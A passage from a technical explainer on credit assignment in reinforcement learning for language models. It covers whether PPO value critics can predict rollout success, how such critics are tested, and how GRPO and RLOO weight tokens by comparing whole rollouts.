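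If a critic's prediction depends only on the problem's difficulty, it stays constant throughout the rollout. At λ = 1, every token then gets nearly the same weight as it would from comparing whole rollouts, and the critic, a second network, uses memory and computation only to reproduce the group average.

### Can a single forward pass compute a value?

The labels carry too little information, but Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bringing Value Models Back* that there is also an obstacle more data wouldn't remove. The policy can spread its work over thousands of tokens, writing down intermediate results and reading them back. An ordinary critic has only one pass through a fixed number of layers to predict, at token 300, how the next 4,700 tokens will turn out. That prediction may take as much sequential computation as solving the problem.

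The argument relies on a theorem in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023). The theorem uses a task based on a logic circuit, where each gate computes AND, OR or NOT from the outputs of earlier gates. The state is the circuit plus the gate outputs computed so far. Each action is a choice of which gate to evaluate next, and the policy receives a reward if the last gate outputs 1. Choosing a good action is easy because any unevaluated gate with known inputs will do, but predicting the reward from the start requires computing the output of the entire circuit.

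Working out a circuit's output is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time (P). Complexity theorists believe that doing many steps in parallel cannot drastically speed up such problems. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, does many computations in parallel but has few layers. If its depth is fixed and its numbers have limited precision, it can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve. Unless TC⁰ equals P, which hardly anyone believes but nobody has disproved, no such transformer of manageable size can predict the reward for all circuits as they grow, although a transformer that first writes out intermediate steps can.

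Feng and Zhong point out that the early steps are the hard ones. At the last step, the value is just the reward. A reasoning model's rollout makes the critic's task easier, because the critic can read results that the policy has already written down. Consistent with this, *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a PPO critic's predictions rose when the text verified a conclusion, but not at the earlier steps that had produced it. The predictions fell when the text ran into a contradiction or resorted to guessing. A critic would behave this way if it couldn't check a step itself and depended on the policy to check it in writing.

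However, the theorem covers only the worst case as circuits grow without limit, so it doesn't establish whether a transformer with 36 layers can judge a particular half-finished solution to a mathematics problem. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) believe that mathematical question answering is inherently sequential, because even a grade-school problem is a graph of quantities that depend on one another. But they allow that most instances in practice may have shortcuts, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. A coarse question can also be much easier than the full one. For example, there is a fast method for deciding whether a number is prime, but no known fast method for finding its factors on an ordinary computer. A critic that can tell a value of 0.9 from a value of 0.1 is already useful, and it may be able to do that without solving the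 problem.

The theorem also concerns the value under the best possible policy, while a PPO critic predicts the success of the current one. The critic's task can be far easier. In Case A, finding the right root might take a long calculation, but the model doesn't do that calculation, so the correct prediction is 0.5. The critic's task can also be harder, because an exact value is an average over every way the current policy might continue.

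Feng and Zhong also fitted small networks to data from four simulated robots. The value function was harder to approximate than the policy in every configuration, similar to the result in their constructed tasks. This makes the general idea more plausible, though controlling a robot is very different from checking a proof.

### The critic-scaling experiment

Shan and colleagues tested the idea on language models. If one-pass critics lack sequential computation, making them bigger should help little. The researchers froze the policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, so that the true values would not change, and trained critics with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to predict the policy's success. For each size they tuned the learning rate and the length of training, then repeated the run with ten random seeds.

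The critics' errors were measured on 14,190 prefixes, which came from cutting one rollout for each of 1,024 problems into segments of about 120 tokens. The value of each prefix was estimated from 16 continuations. Average error was similar for critics of every size, and at each size it varied sharply from one seed to the next.

Measurement noise explains only a small part of these errors. With 16 continuations, it adds at most 0.25/16 ≈ 0.016 to the squared error. In a related comparison on the same dataset, an ordinary critic had a squared error of 0.067, so at least three-quarters of that error came from the critic itself.

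The theory predicts the flat curve, but other explanations are possible. Whether a network can represent a function doesn't depend on the random seed, so if one seed gives a much lower error than another at the same size, the worse run failed because of how it trained. Expressiveness can at most explain the error that remains in the best runs.

Shan and colleagues' critics may also have had too little data. Their longest runs used 200 steps, or about 200,000 rollouts, just over a third as many as Li and colleagues used. Li and colleagues' one-pass critic was still getting better at ranking attempts late in training. Shan and colleagues report that their critics had converged, but they tried only 100 and 200 training steps.

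Finally, the experiment varied width much more than depth, although depth is what should matter under the theory. The 14-billion-parameter model has about 23 times as many parameters as the smallest model, but only 40 layers compared with 28. Liu and colleagues cite a robotics experiment in which networks with 8 narrow layers controlled a simulated humanoid better than networks with 4 layers that were 16 times as wide. Comparing critics of equal size but very different depth would test the argument more directly.

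Shan and colleagues claim only that limited expressiveness is part of the difficulty. They also found that critics that write out their reasoning before predicting a value had lower errors at every size, but these critics differ from ordinary ones in more than the amount of computation.

### Chance, missing information and missing computation

A value network's squared error therefore has three sources, each with a different remedy. One is chance, which accounts for the whole 0.25 in Case A and for 0.09 in Case B after the minus sign. A larger network or a better loss can't reduce it, because the outcome depends on random choices the policy hasn't made yet. Averaging over many continuations removes it from a measurement, as in the benchmark of Shan and colleagues, but ordinary training labels contain all of it.

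Prediction is also hard because the network lacks information. Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, note that a critic has to infer from the prefix both the correct answer and how the policy will continue. The prefix determines the correct answer but contains little information about the policy. The same half-finished solution may have a value of 0.9 for a strong model and 0.2 for a weak one. A critic can learn how a policy tends to continue only from that policy's rollouts, so the shortage of independent outcomes is a problem here too. These tendencies also change during training.

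Being good at mathematics doesn't make up for this. Shan and colleagues asked GPT-5, a far stronger model than the policy, to estimate the policy's chances of answering correctly from partial solutions. Its squared error was 0.164. Giving it the policy's size and average success rate reduced the error to 0.129, still nearly twice that of the ordinary critic trained on the policy's own rollouts.

The third difficulty is that a critic may be unable to work out the answer in one pass, even when its input contains the whole problem. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, tried to reduce the computation needed by giving the reference answer to the critic but not to the policy. Because the prompt already determines the answer, this leaves the true values unchanged while giving the critic less to work out.

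They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 problems that it could already sometimes solve. When the critic could see the answer, it explained more of the variance in rewards, and the policy's training reward rose faster. So part of the ordinary critic's error came from having to find the answer itself, which a network might fail to do because it lacks either the knowledge or enough sequential steps. With the better critic, the policy's accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose faster but also peaked and began to fall earlier, as the policy overfitted the small training set.

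## Testing whether a value network can tell attempts apart

Qi and colleagues judged their critics by explained variance, the usual check on a value network. It is the share of the variation in rewards that the critic's predictions account for:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(R - V_\phi(s))}{\text{Var}(R)}$$

Developers can measure explained variance at every training step with almost no extra computation, and it immediately reveals a broken critic. Li and colleagues' critic started training with a score of −32, meaning the variance of its errors was 33 times that of the rewards. By step 800, the score had risen to about 0.55.

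However, a critic that has learned only how hard each problem is can also score well. The tests below are harder to pass.

### The flaw in explained variance

Suppose the policy solves half of its training problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic learns to tell the two kinds apart from the prompt, and predicts 0.95 or 0.05 at every token of every attempt. The variance of the rewards is 0.25, and that of the critic's errors is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, so its explained variance is 1 − 0.0475/0.25 = 0.81. But the critic gives every attempt at the same problem the same score, so it ranks them no better than chance.

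Pooling all the attempts and computing one AUC doesn't help. The easy problems produce 95% of the correct attempts, and the hard problems produce 95% of the incorrect ones. A random correct attempt therefore scores higher than a random incorrect one about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). Nearly all the remaining pairs are ties, and counting each tie as half brings the AUC to 0.95.

Kazemnejad and colleagues computed explained variance for the critics in their PPO runs, got between 0.7 and 0.9 depending on the model and dataset, and took this as a sign that the critics were well trained. Their formula uses Monte Carlo values in place of the 0-or-1 rewards, which gives a critic that predicts from difficulty alone an even higher score. In the example above, the problems' success rates have a variance of 0.45² = 0.2025, and the critic's score becomes 0.2025 divided by the variance of the true values.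 That variance can't exceed 0.25, so the score is between 0.81 and 1.

Within a single training run, explained variance is still a useful gauge of progress. Across nine checkpoints of the critic that Li and colleagues trained, it had a correlation of 0.91 with the critic's ability to rank attempts at the same problem. But its absolute level can overstate how well the critic ranks them. On prefixes cut at 1,024 tokens, the finished critic had an explained variance of 0.55, about the same as during training, yet it scored a correct attempt above an incorrect one at the same problem only 60% of the time.

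### Ranking alternative next steps

In the most direct test, the policy writes several different next steps from a single prefix. Continuations sampled after each step show which one is best, and the critic passes if it gives that step its highest score. All the candidates share the same prompt and earlier text, so the critic can't use the difficulty of the problem to tell them apart.

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH problems, using five possible next steps and 256 continuations after each. Random guessing would pick the best step 20% of the time. The PPO critic stayed near that level for most of training and improved only slightly towards the end.

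Near-ties between steps probably don't explain the critic's poor result. They do make the test less reliable, since most steps barely change the chance of success. If two steps lead to success 60% and 62% of the time, 256 continuations from each can't reliably show which is better, and a critic shouldn't be penalized for choosing the other one. But near-ties would also have hurt the alternative that Kazemnejad and colleagues propose, which replaces the critic with sampled continuations (nine by default). That method found the best step with high accuracy in the same test.

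Exact ties may make sampling look better than it is. When all five steps lead to certain success, nine continuations from each give five scores of exactly 1. A network's five predictions always differ a little, so an arbitrary one ranks highest. A stricter test would keep only prefixes where the best and worst steps differ by several standard errors.

The same critic scored much better on a more lenient measure. By the end of training, 65% of its predictions fell within 0.05 of the sampled value. Many prefixes are almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail, and a critic can predict their values closely without being able to compare two ways of continuing.

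### Comparing the critic with a group average

An error of 0.11 or 0.16 is hard to interpret without knowing the error from giving every prefix its problem's average reward, which is what training without a critic does.

In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this comparison. They froze the policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and cut its rollouts on about 1,000 mathematics problems into about 5,000 prefixes. They estimated the reference value of each prefix from 20 continuations. They kept only problems that the policy solved between 10% and 80% of the time. This removes the differences in difficulty that are easiest to detect, which makes the test harder for a critic that has learned only to judge how difficult a problem is.

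With λ = 1, the PPO critic had an average absolute error of 0.161 on problems it hadn't trained on, compared with 0.164 for the average reward of 40 rollouts of the same problem. The critic's error fell to 0.152 after it trained on the benchmark's own rollouts. With λ = 0.95, where the critic learns partly from its own later predictions, its error on unseen problems was 0.169, slightly worse than the group average.

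The pattern was the same in other subjects with a policy of 3 billion parameters. Even on data it had trained on, the critic's error in mathematics, science, general questions and programming was only 8 to 10% lower than the group average's. On the problems with many numbers, the critic's error was 0.159. Using the reward of one continuation sampled from the prefix as the estimate gave an error of 0.223, but using two continuations lowered it to 0.133.

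Chen and colleagues conclude that the critic's values collapse to the group average. As further evidence, they subtracted the group average from each of the critic's predictions and found that the differences clustered around zero, with a wider spread on unseen problems.

The conclusion slightly underrates the critic, though. Two methods can have the same average error and still disagree about individual prefixes. On unseen problems, the critic also had to estimate difficulty from the text, while the group average used 40 attempts at the same problem. A critic that estimated difficulty imperfectly and used no other information should have done worse than the group average, so this one was probably getting some information from the reasoning. The references are also noisy. With 20 continuations, their standard error can reach 0.11, which adds to both methods' errors and hides some of the difference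 between them.

In experiments by Kazemnejad and colleagues, the critic had an average error of 0.11, compared with 0.15 or more for the group average. But their groups had only eight rollouts, and an average of eight outcomes has a standard error of up to 0.18. A critic could therefore have lower error just by estimating the problem's difficulty with less noise, even if it couldn't tell attempts apart. A fair comparison needs groups large enough to make the average precise.

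### Checking the direction of each change

In the TPPO study, Wang and colleagues tested whether the critic follows changes in value along a rollout, which determine how credit differs between tokens. They used the nine-point measurements described earlier, on eight responses to each of 64 training problems. For each stretch between neighbouring points, they checked whether the critic's prediction moved in the same direction as the Monte Carlo value, leaving out stretches where the Monte Carlo value didn't change.

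The ordinary PPO critic got the direction right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last. The problems came from the training set, which should have made the task easier.

Neither a changing policy nor sampling noise explains the critic's poor accuracy. When Wang and colleagues froze the policy and trained a critic on it, the critic was right 50.5% of the time, and switching to a loss designed for probabilities raised this only to 50.7%. Sampling noise can flip the sign of a small change but matters less for large ones, so a good critic should do noticeably better on large changes. On changes larger than one standard error, the critic trained on the frozen policy was right 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 49.6% to 52.7%.

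The decline to 45.91% is odd, because a critic that had learned nothing should stay near 50%. If the last checkpoint's 1,991 usable stretches were independent, the result would be more than three standard errors below chance. They come from only 512 responses, so the true uncertainty is larger, but the effect may be real.

One possible cause is a steady drift in the critic's predictions. Suppose a prefix has a value of 0.9, and the next stretch raises it to 0.95 two times out of three and lowers it to 0.8 one time out of three. The average must stay at 0.9, but rises are twice as common as falls. A critic whose predictions always fell slightly would get only a third of the directions right, and one whose predictions always rose slightly would get two-thirds right, even if neither critic's predictions depended on the mathematics in the text. Sign accuracy is therefore easier to interpret next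 to the score of a simple rule such as "always up".

The measure also gives a change of 0.02 the same weight as a change of 0.99, although the larger change affects the policy update far more. And because the nine points run from 10% to 90% of the response, the measure leaves out the last tenth, where the answer usually appears.

### Following attempts at the same problem

Another way to test a critic is to plot its predictions along several attempts at one problem and see when those for correct and incorrect attempts diverge. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind TPPO, did this in *SPPO* with a PPO critic trained on responses of up to 8,192 tokens. In their first example and in ten randomly chosen problems, the curves for correct and incorrect attempts stay mixed together until the last few tokens, when the predictions rise for correct attempts and fall for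 incorrect ones.

Wang and colleagues call this the tail effect and blame it for PPO's failures on long reasoning. They object especially to the advantage vanishing near the end of a correct attempt. But the advantage should be near zero once the outcome is practically settled, because the true value is then close to 1 and the remaining tokens deserve almost no credit. The critic would be at fault if the true values had already separated in the middle of the attempt and its predictions had not. The plots can't establish this because they don't include Monte Carlo values. In Case A, where the attempts differ only in a random choice of root at the end, a perfect critic would produce exactly the same plots.

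Within-problem AUC puts a number on what these plots show. Li and colleagues computed it at more prefix lengths than those given earlier, and separately for the attempts that were still running:

| Tokens visible | AUC, all attempts | Within-problem AUC | Within-problem AUC, attempts still running (problems) | Attempts finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.958 | 0.526 | 0.521 (46) | 0.3% |
| 512 | 0.961 | 0.477 | 0.470 (46) | 0.3% |
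| 1,024 | 0.967 | 0.600 | 0.603 (46) | 0.4% |
| 2,048 | 0.967 | 0.647 | 0.645 (46) | 14.1% |
| 3,072 | 0.969 | 0.735 | 0.700 (41) | 39.5% |
| 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.836 | 0.844 (30) | 61.5% |
| 4,608 | 0.978 | 0.852 | 0.909 (21) | 68.6% |
| 4,864 | 0.979 | 0.846 | 0.921 (14) | 72.1% |
| 5,120 | 0.979 | 0.843 | 0.885 (12) | 76.2% |

The AUC over all attempts starts about where the imaginary critic with its two fixed predictions would be, and it barely rises from there.

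With eight attempts at each of the 46 problems that had both outcomes, random guessing would typically give a within-problem AUC 0.03 to 0.05 away from 0.5. The results at 256 and 512 tokens are therefore indistinguishable from guessing, and the critic first ranks attempts detectably better than chance at about 1,024 tokens. The last few figures for attempts still running come from too few problems for the differences between them to be meaningful.

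Even a perfect critic's within-problem AUC is limited. In Case B, no critic can beat 0.5 before token 300. After that, 90% of the correct attempts and 10% of the incorrect ones have the right sign, so even perfect predictions reach only 0.90. On real problems, one can find this ceiling by sampling continuations from the same prefixes and computing the within-problem AUC of the resulting Monte Carlo values. If the ceiling is unknown, a score of 0.84 could be close to the best possible or well short of it.

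### Does the critic respond only to the answer?

Li and colleagues describe the attempts still running at 4,096 tokens as having no answer yet, and take their high scores to suggest that the critic can recognise a promising attempt before the answer appears. But some of these attempts probably did contain an answer, because a model can write one down and then go on checking it. In a sample of 256 attempts by the same policy, each contained 1.6 boxed answers on average.

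The length limit also complicates the test, because a critic could rank attempts well just by recognising which ones were about to finish. Of the attempts still running at 4,096 tokens, 62% were still running at 5,120, the limit in training. If the verifier marked them at that point, most counted as wrong. In a larger set of measurements by Li and colleagues, only 8 to 14% of the attempts cut off at this limit were correct.

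Li and colleagues reply that their critic ranks the cut-off attempts among themselves about as well as it ranks all attempts, with a within-problem AUC of 0.83. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the critic may only be detecting whether an attempt contains an answer. A cut-off attempt can be correct only if it has already written the right answer, while many of the incorrect ones presumably never reached an answer.

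Comparing only attempts that finished is least open to these objections. They all had room to reach an answer, so the critic has to judge whether the answer is right. Reading the complete text, the critic scored 0.746 at ranking these attempts, up from 0.608 early in its training. Length doesn't explain much of the critic's overall performance either. Over all attempts, finished or not, the critic scored 0.837, while a rule that always prefers the shorter of two attempts scored 0.583.

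At 2,048 tokens, when six out of seven attempts were still running and most had a long way to go, the critic already scored a modest 0.645 at ranking them. A well-trained critic seems to pick up something about the quality of unfinished reasoning, though less than the figures of 0.84 to 0.92 suggest.

Among finished and unfinished attempts at the same problem with the same outcome, the critic also gave longer ones lower scores (the correlation was −0.43). The outcome is fixed by the last token, so this difference in scores is a bias at that point. Li and colleagues estimated and subtracted the bias, which lowered the AUC over all attempts from 0.959 to 0.941, so a little of the critic's apparent skill had come from length.

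### What a good ranking can hide

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, but the policy update uses their size. Between training steps 200 and 300, Li and colleagues' critic became slightly better at ranking, while the share of its scores outside the range from 0 to 1 rose from 4% to 56%. If a critic predicts 1.2 at some point in a correct attempt, the advantage there is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so before any rescaling the update would make a correct attempt less likely. A critic therefore also needs a calibration check. Among prefixes with a predicted value of about 0.7, roughly 70% of continuations should succeed.

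Explained variance, at least in the form given above, only partly fills this gap. It falls when predictions are too spread out, but adding 0.3 to every prediction leaves it unchanged.

The test attempts also have to be generated under the conditions in which the critic will be used. Li and colleagues first took long attempts and gave the critic only the first 1,024 tokens of each. Explained variance was 0.55, and 88% of the attempts that scored above a fixed threshold were correct. They then had the policy generate new attempts with an actual limit of 1,024 tokens. Explained variance dropped to −0.49, and only 21% of the attempts above the threshold were correct.

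The prefixes in the two tests were equally long, but under the real limit only 0.7% of the attempts finished. The same half-page of algebra can have a value of 0.8 when 4,000 tokens remain and near 0 when none do. A critic that was useless under the short limit would have passed a test on shortened copies of long attempts.

### Where in a rollout the error is largest

The studies seem to disagree about which part of a rollout gives critics the most trouble:

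| Study | Longest response in training | Measure | Change along the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemnejad and colleagues | 1,024 tokens | Absolute error | Error grows |
| Wang and colleagues, TPPO | 8,192 tokens | Absolute error | Error of their redesigned critic grows; the ordinary critic's is larger throughout |
| Wang and colleagues, SPPO | 8,192 tokens | Plotted predictions | Correct and incorrect attempts separate near the end |
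| Li and colleagues | 8,192, later 5,120 tokens | Within-problem AUC | Ranking improves |

Much of the disagreement comes from the measures. A critic's average error can grow while its ranking of attempts improves, as in Case B. Before token 300, every attempt has a value of 0.5, so a critic that predicts 0.5 has an error of zero and a within-problem AUC of 0.5. After token 300, suppose its predictions change too little in response to the minus sign, to 0.6 for the attempts that kept it and 0.4 for those that lost it. The true values are 0.9 and 0.1, so its error has grown from 0 to 0.3. Its within-problem AUC has risen to 0.90, which is as high as any critic could get.

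The same thing happens in general because the true values of different attempts at a problem spread out as the rollouts go on. At the start, all attempts have the same value, and a critic that has learned the problem's difficulty is nearly right about all of them. By the end, the values have moved to 0 or 1. If the policy solves the problem half the time, a critic that still predicts 0.5 at the end is off by 0.5 on every attempt.

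Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest a different reason for the growing error. Early steps of a solution resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memorisation, while later steps are more varied and require it to generalise. Their finding that PPO training diverged at a sampling temperature of 1.0 fits this explanation. Temperature controls how random the model's choices are, and attempts vary more at 1.0 than at the 0.6 they normally used. Memorisation may well play a part, but the error would grow even without it.

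A critic with near-random sign accuracy, like the one in the TPPO study, could still rank attempts fairly well late in the rollout. Suppose a critic's predictions rise by 0.02 per stretch in attempts that are going well and fall by 0.02 per stretch in attempts that are going badly, with random noise of 0.1 (one standard deviation) on each prediction. The direction of a single change would be right only 56% of the time, because the noise is much larger than the change. After eight stretches, predictions for the two kinds of attempt would differ by 0.32 on average, and the critic would rank a pair correctly 99% of the time. Such a critic could help to judge a nearly complete attempt but would be almost no use for crediting a particular step.

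The SPPO plots look much worse than the scan by Li and colleagues on how early the ranking becomes useful. Part of the difference may come from judging plots by eye. At a within-problem AUC of 0.70, three pairs in ten are in the wrong order, so a handful of curves would look tangled. Averaging over dozens of problems reveals a weak signal in the middle of an attempt that a reader would miss in those curves.

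The critics were also trained very differently. Li and colleagues kept their run stable with one small policy update per batch. In the SPPO study, Wang and colleagues stopped a standard PPO run after 500 steps because its accuracy was collapsing. At 256 rollouts per step, that critic had trained on about 128,000 rollouts, less than a quarter as many as Li and colleagues' critic, and those rollouts came from a deteriorating policy. Wang and colleagues' plots may therefore reflect an unstable training run as much as they reflect value networks in general.

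## Comparing whole rollouts

A method that never predicts the value of an unfinished solution can't be misled by a bad prediction. Developers can drop the value network and compare several rollouts of the same problem with one another instead. For each problem, a training step works like this:

1. The policy writes a group of $G$ rollouts.
2. The verifier gives each final answer a reward of 0 or 1.
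3. The training program computes a baseline from the group's rewards and subtracts it from each reward.
4. The result becomes the weight $w_t$ of every token in that rollout, from the first to the last.

A typical critic mostly learns how difficult each problem is. All the rollouts in a group attempt the same problem, so its difficulty cancels out in step 3. RLOO and GRPO both entered language-model training in February 2024.

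### RLOO and GRPO

RLOO stands for REINFORCE Leave-One-Out. REINFORCE, from 1992, is the basic policy gradient method, which weights each choice by the reward that followed it. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, took the leave-one-out version from a 2019 paper by Kool and colleagues and used it to train chatbots on human preferences. The baseline for each rollout is the average reward of the others:

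$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

A rollout's baseline excludes its own reward, so the baseline doesn't depend on the tokens being evaluated. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that this keeps the gradient estimate exactly unbiased.

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that when only complete answers earn a reward, treating the whole answer as one action makes more sense than treating each token as an action. Both views give the same basic gradient, because weighting the whole answer applies the same weight to every token in it.

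They also varied λ in PPO, using models with 7 billion parameters. The reward rose steadily with λ and was highest at λ = 1, where the critic serves only as a baseline. They attribute this to pretrained models putting most of their probability on a few tokens at each step, which makes the gradient less noisy than in classic reinforcement learning, so accepting bias to reduce noise gains little. However, they tested this on chat replies and summaries, and the noise grows with the length of the text.

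GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematics model by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Its reasons for dropping the value network are the familiar ones of memory and the difficulty of predicting accurately at every token. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, $\bar R$, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, $\sigma$:

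$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma}$$

This number replaces $\hat{A}_t$ in PPO's clipped objective at every token of the rollout. GRPO averages the objective over the tokens of each rollout, then over the rollouts in the group. The original version also included a KL penalty. The first GRPO run used 64 rollouts per question, each at most 1,024 tokens long, with rewards from a learned reward model instead of a verifier.

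Unlike RLOO, GRPO includes a rollout's own reward in the average. This matters less than it might seem, because

$$R_i - \bar R = \frac{G-1}{G}\,A_i^{\text{RLOO}}.$$

In a group of eight, including a rollout's own reward in the average shrinks every weight to seven-eighths of its RLOO size, which leaves the direction of the update unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, GRPO and RLOO differ in practice mainly in how they apply the KL penalty and whether they clip.

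### The weights as a function of the success rate

With rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO's weights depend only on the share of correct rollouts. If $k$ of the $G$ rollouts are correct, the mean reward is $p = k/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A correct rollout therefore gets

$$\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},$$

and an incorrect one gets

$$\frac{0-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

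Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so GRPO gives each correct rollout +1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58. RLOO compares a correct rollout with seven others, one of which is correct, and gives it 1 − 1/7 = +0.857. An incorrect rollout gets 0 − 2/7 = −0.286. Other groups of eight work out as follows:

| Correct rollouts | GRPO, correct | GRPO, incorrect | RLOO, correct | RLOO, incorrect |
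|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +1.000 | −0.143 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.857 | −0.286 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.571 | −0.571 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.286 | −0.857 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.143 | −1.000 |

GRPO and RLOO both give the rarer outcome more weight, and within a group, GRPO's weights are a constant multiple of RLOO's. That multiple is 1.75 when half the rollouts are correct and 2.65 when only one is. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, lopsided groups have relatively more influence on training than they do under RLOO.

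Vojnovic and Yun (2025) work out the extreme cases in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* In a group of two with different rewards, the better rollout gets +1 and the worse one gets −1, however far apart the rewards are. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the formula gives 0/0, which they define as 0, so the group has no effect on the policy. As in the table, they divide by $G$ when computing the standard deviation. Dividing by $G-1$ instead would change +1.73 and −0.58 to +1.62 and −0.54.

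The advantages in every group add up to zero. With two of eight answers correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58, and the eight values sum to exactly zero before rounding.

### Why one weight for every token can work

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) calls uniform weights a failure of credit assignment, because a filler phrase gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. This is true of a single rollout, but the errors average out over many rollouts, as they do in PPO with λ = 1.

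In Case B, the lost minus sign, if the baseline is 0.5, a rollout that kept the sign gets a weight of +0.5 nine times out of ten and −0.5 one time out of ten. The average weight on the minus sign is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4, which is its true advantage.

Comparing whole rollouts is noisy because each token's weight also contains the contributions of all the other tokens. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) predicts that these other contributions will be much larger in long rollouts. If the noise had to average out separately for every token, training might need an impractical number of rollouts, so it matters how much of the noise already cancels within a single group.

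### Text that several rollouts share

*All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) illustrates the noise with two responses, one right and one wrong, that differ only in the last token. The eight opening tokens they share get a positive weight in the right response and a negative weight in the wrong one. The paper rightly describes this as a high-variance estimate and not a systematic error. The noise on those tokens can disappear, however, if both responses are in the same update.

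Let $g$ be the gradient of a token's log-probability after a particular prefix. If several rollouts contain that token after exactly the same prefix, $g$ is the same in all of them, and their combined contribution is

$$g \sum_i A_i,$$

where the sum runs over the rollouts that share the text. For text shared by the whole group, the advantages sum to zero and the contribution vanishes.

In Case A, whole-rollout rewards correctly put all the credit on the answer token, without a critic. The shared derivation has zero advantage, and only the random choice of root matters. With two of eight rollouts correct, the advantages sum to 2 × 1.73 = +3.46 for the right root and −3.46 for the wrong root.

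The same arithmetic applies to text that only part of the group shares. Suppose all eight rollouts begin with the same sentence. Three then continue with the same longer passage, and two of these three are correct. The other five continue with a different passage, and all five are wrong.

| Text | Rollouts containing it | Correct | Net push under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence | 8 | 2 | 0 |
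| First passage | 3 | 2 | +2.89 |
| Second passage | 5 | 0 | −2.89 |
| Unshared text of a correct rollout | 1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Unshared text of an incorrect rollout | 1 | 0 | −0.58 |

The figure for the first passage is 2 × 1.73 − 0.58 = 2.89. Comparing success rates gives the same total. Two-thirds of the rollouts with this passage succeeded, compared with a quarter of the whole group, so each of the three rollouts contributes (0.667 − 0.25)/0.433 = 0.96 on average. The rollouts that share a passage act as Monte Carlo continuations from its end, so GRPO is comparing the estimated value of that prefix with the estimated value of the bare prompt.

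This only works if the preceding text is identical, because a single different word earlier changes the model's internal state and therefore the gradient.

Every token also needs the same weight in the update, but the original GRPO formula divides each rollout's contribution by its length. Suppose four correct rollouts have 1,000 tokens each and four incorrect ones have 2,000. A token in their shared opening then gets 4/1,000 − 4/2,000 = +0.002, while a token that occurs in only one correct rollout gets +0.001. The shared token is reinforced twice as strongly, even though the opening has no effect on the outcome. Many newer implementations give every token in the batch equal weight.

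Finally, all the rollouts have to be in the same gradient step, without clipping. With several steps per batch, PPO's clipping can block updates that would raise the probability of a token that has already become 20% more likely, while still allowing updates that lower it.

### The hidden process reward

Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove the general result in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*. They arrange a group's rollouts in a tree that branches wherever the texts diverge. Each stretch of text between two branching points counts as a step, and its reward is the average final reward of all the rollouts that pass through it. GRPO with these step rewards has exactly the same objective as with outcome rewards, assuming equal token weights and one update per batch.

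The proof regroups the terms of a sum. Rollouts that share a stretch of text have identical gradients there, so replacing their individual rewards with the average leaves the total unchanged. The theorem therefore only identifies step-level credit that was already in the update. "Process reward" is a slightly misleading name, since the step rewards are estimates of values. These estimates are rough. In the example above, the first passage gets a value of 2/3 from three rollouts, with a standard error of 0.27.

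How much this matters depends on how much text real rollouts share. Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems and built the tree for every group. In groups of six rollouts, all but 12 of about 6,700 trees (99.8%) had branches below the root, meaning that at least two rollouts still shared the same text after the group first split. All 1,100 groups of 36 rollouts had such branches.

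These percentages overstate the effect because they count two rollouts even if they share only a few extra words at the beginning. The share of each rollout's tokens that lie in a common prefix is more informative. Sullivan and Koller found that this share rose sharply during training, along with the number of branching points, as the model's attempts became more alike. Their sampling temperature of 0.75 and limit of 4,096 new tokens favoured overlap.

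A rough calculation suggests that the overlap is small in long rollouts. If two rollouts have a 99% chance of choosing the same token at each step, they share about 100 tokens on average before they diverge, or 2% of a 5,000-token rollout. The closest pair in a large group will share more, but most of the text, including the minus sign at token 300 in Case B, would usually come after they diverge.

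Sullivan and Koller also see a flaw in the hidden rewards. A passage's net push grows with the number of rollouts that contain it, so a common passage with a below-average success rate gets a strong negative push even if one of its rollouts was the best in the group. Their modified method, λ-GRPO, divides each token's weight by the number of rollouts that share it. (This λ labels a set of rollouts and has nothing to do with the λ of advantage estimation.)

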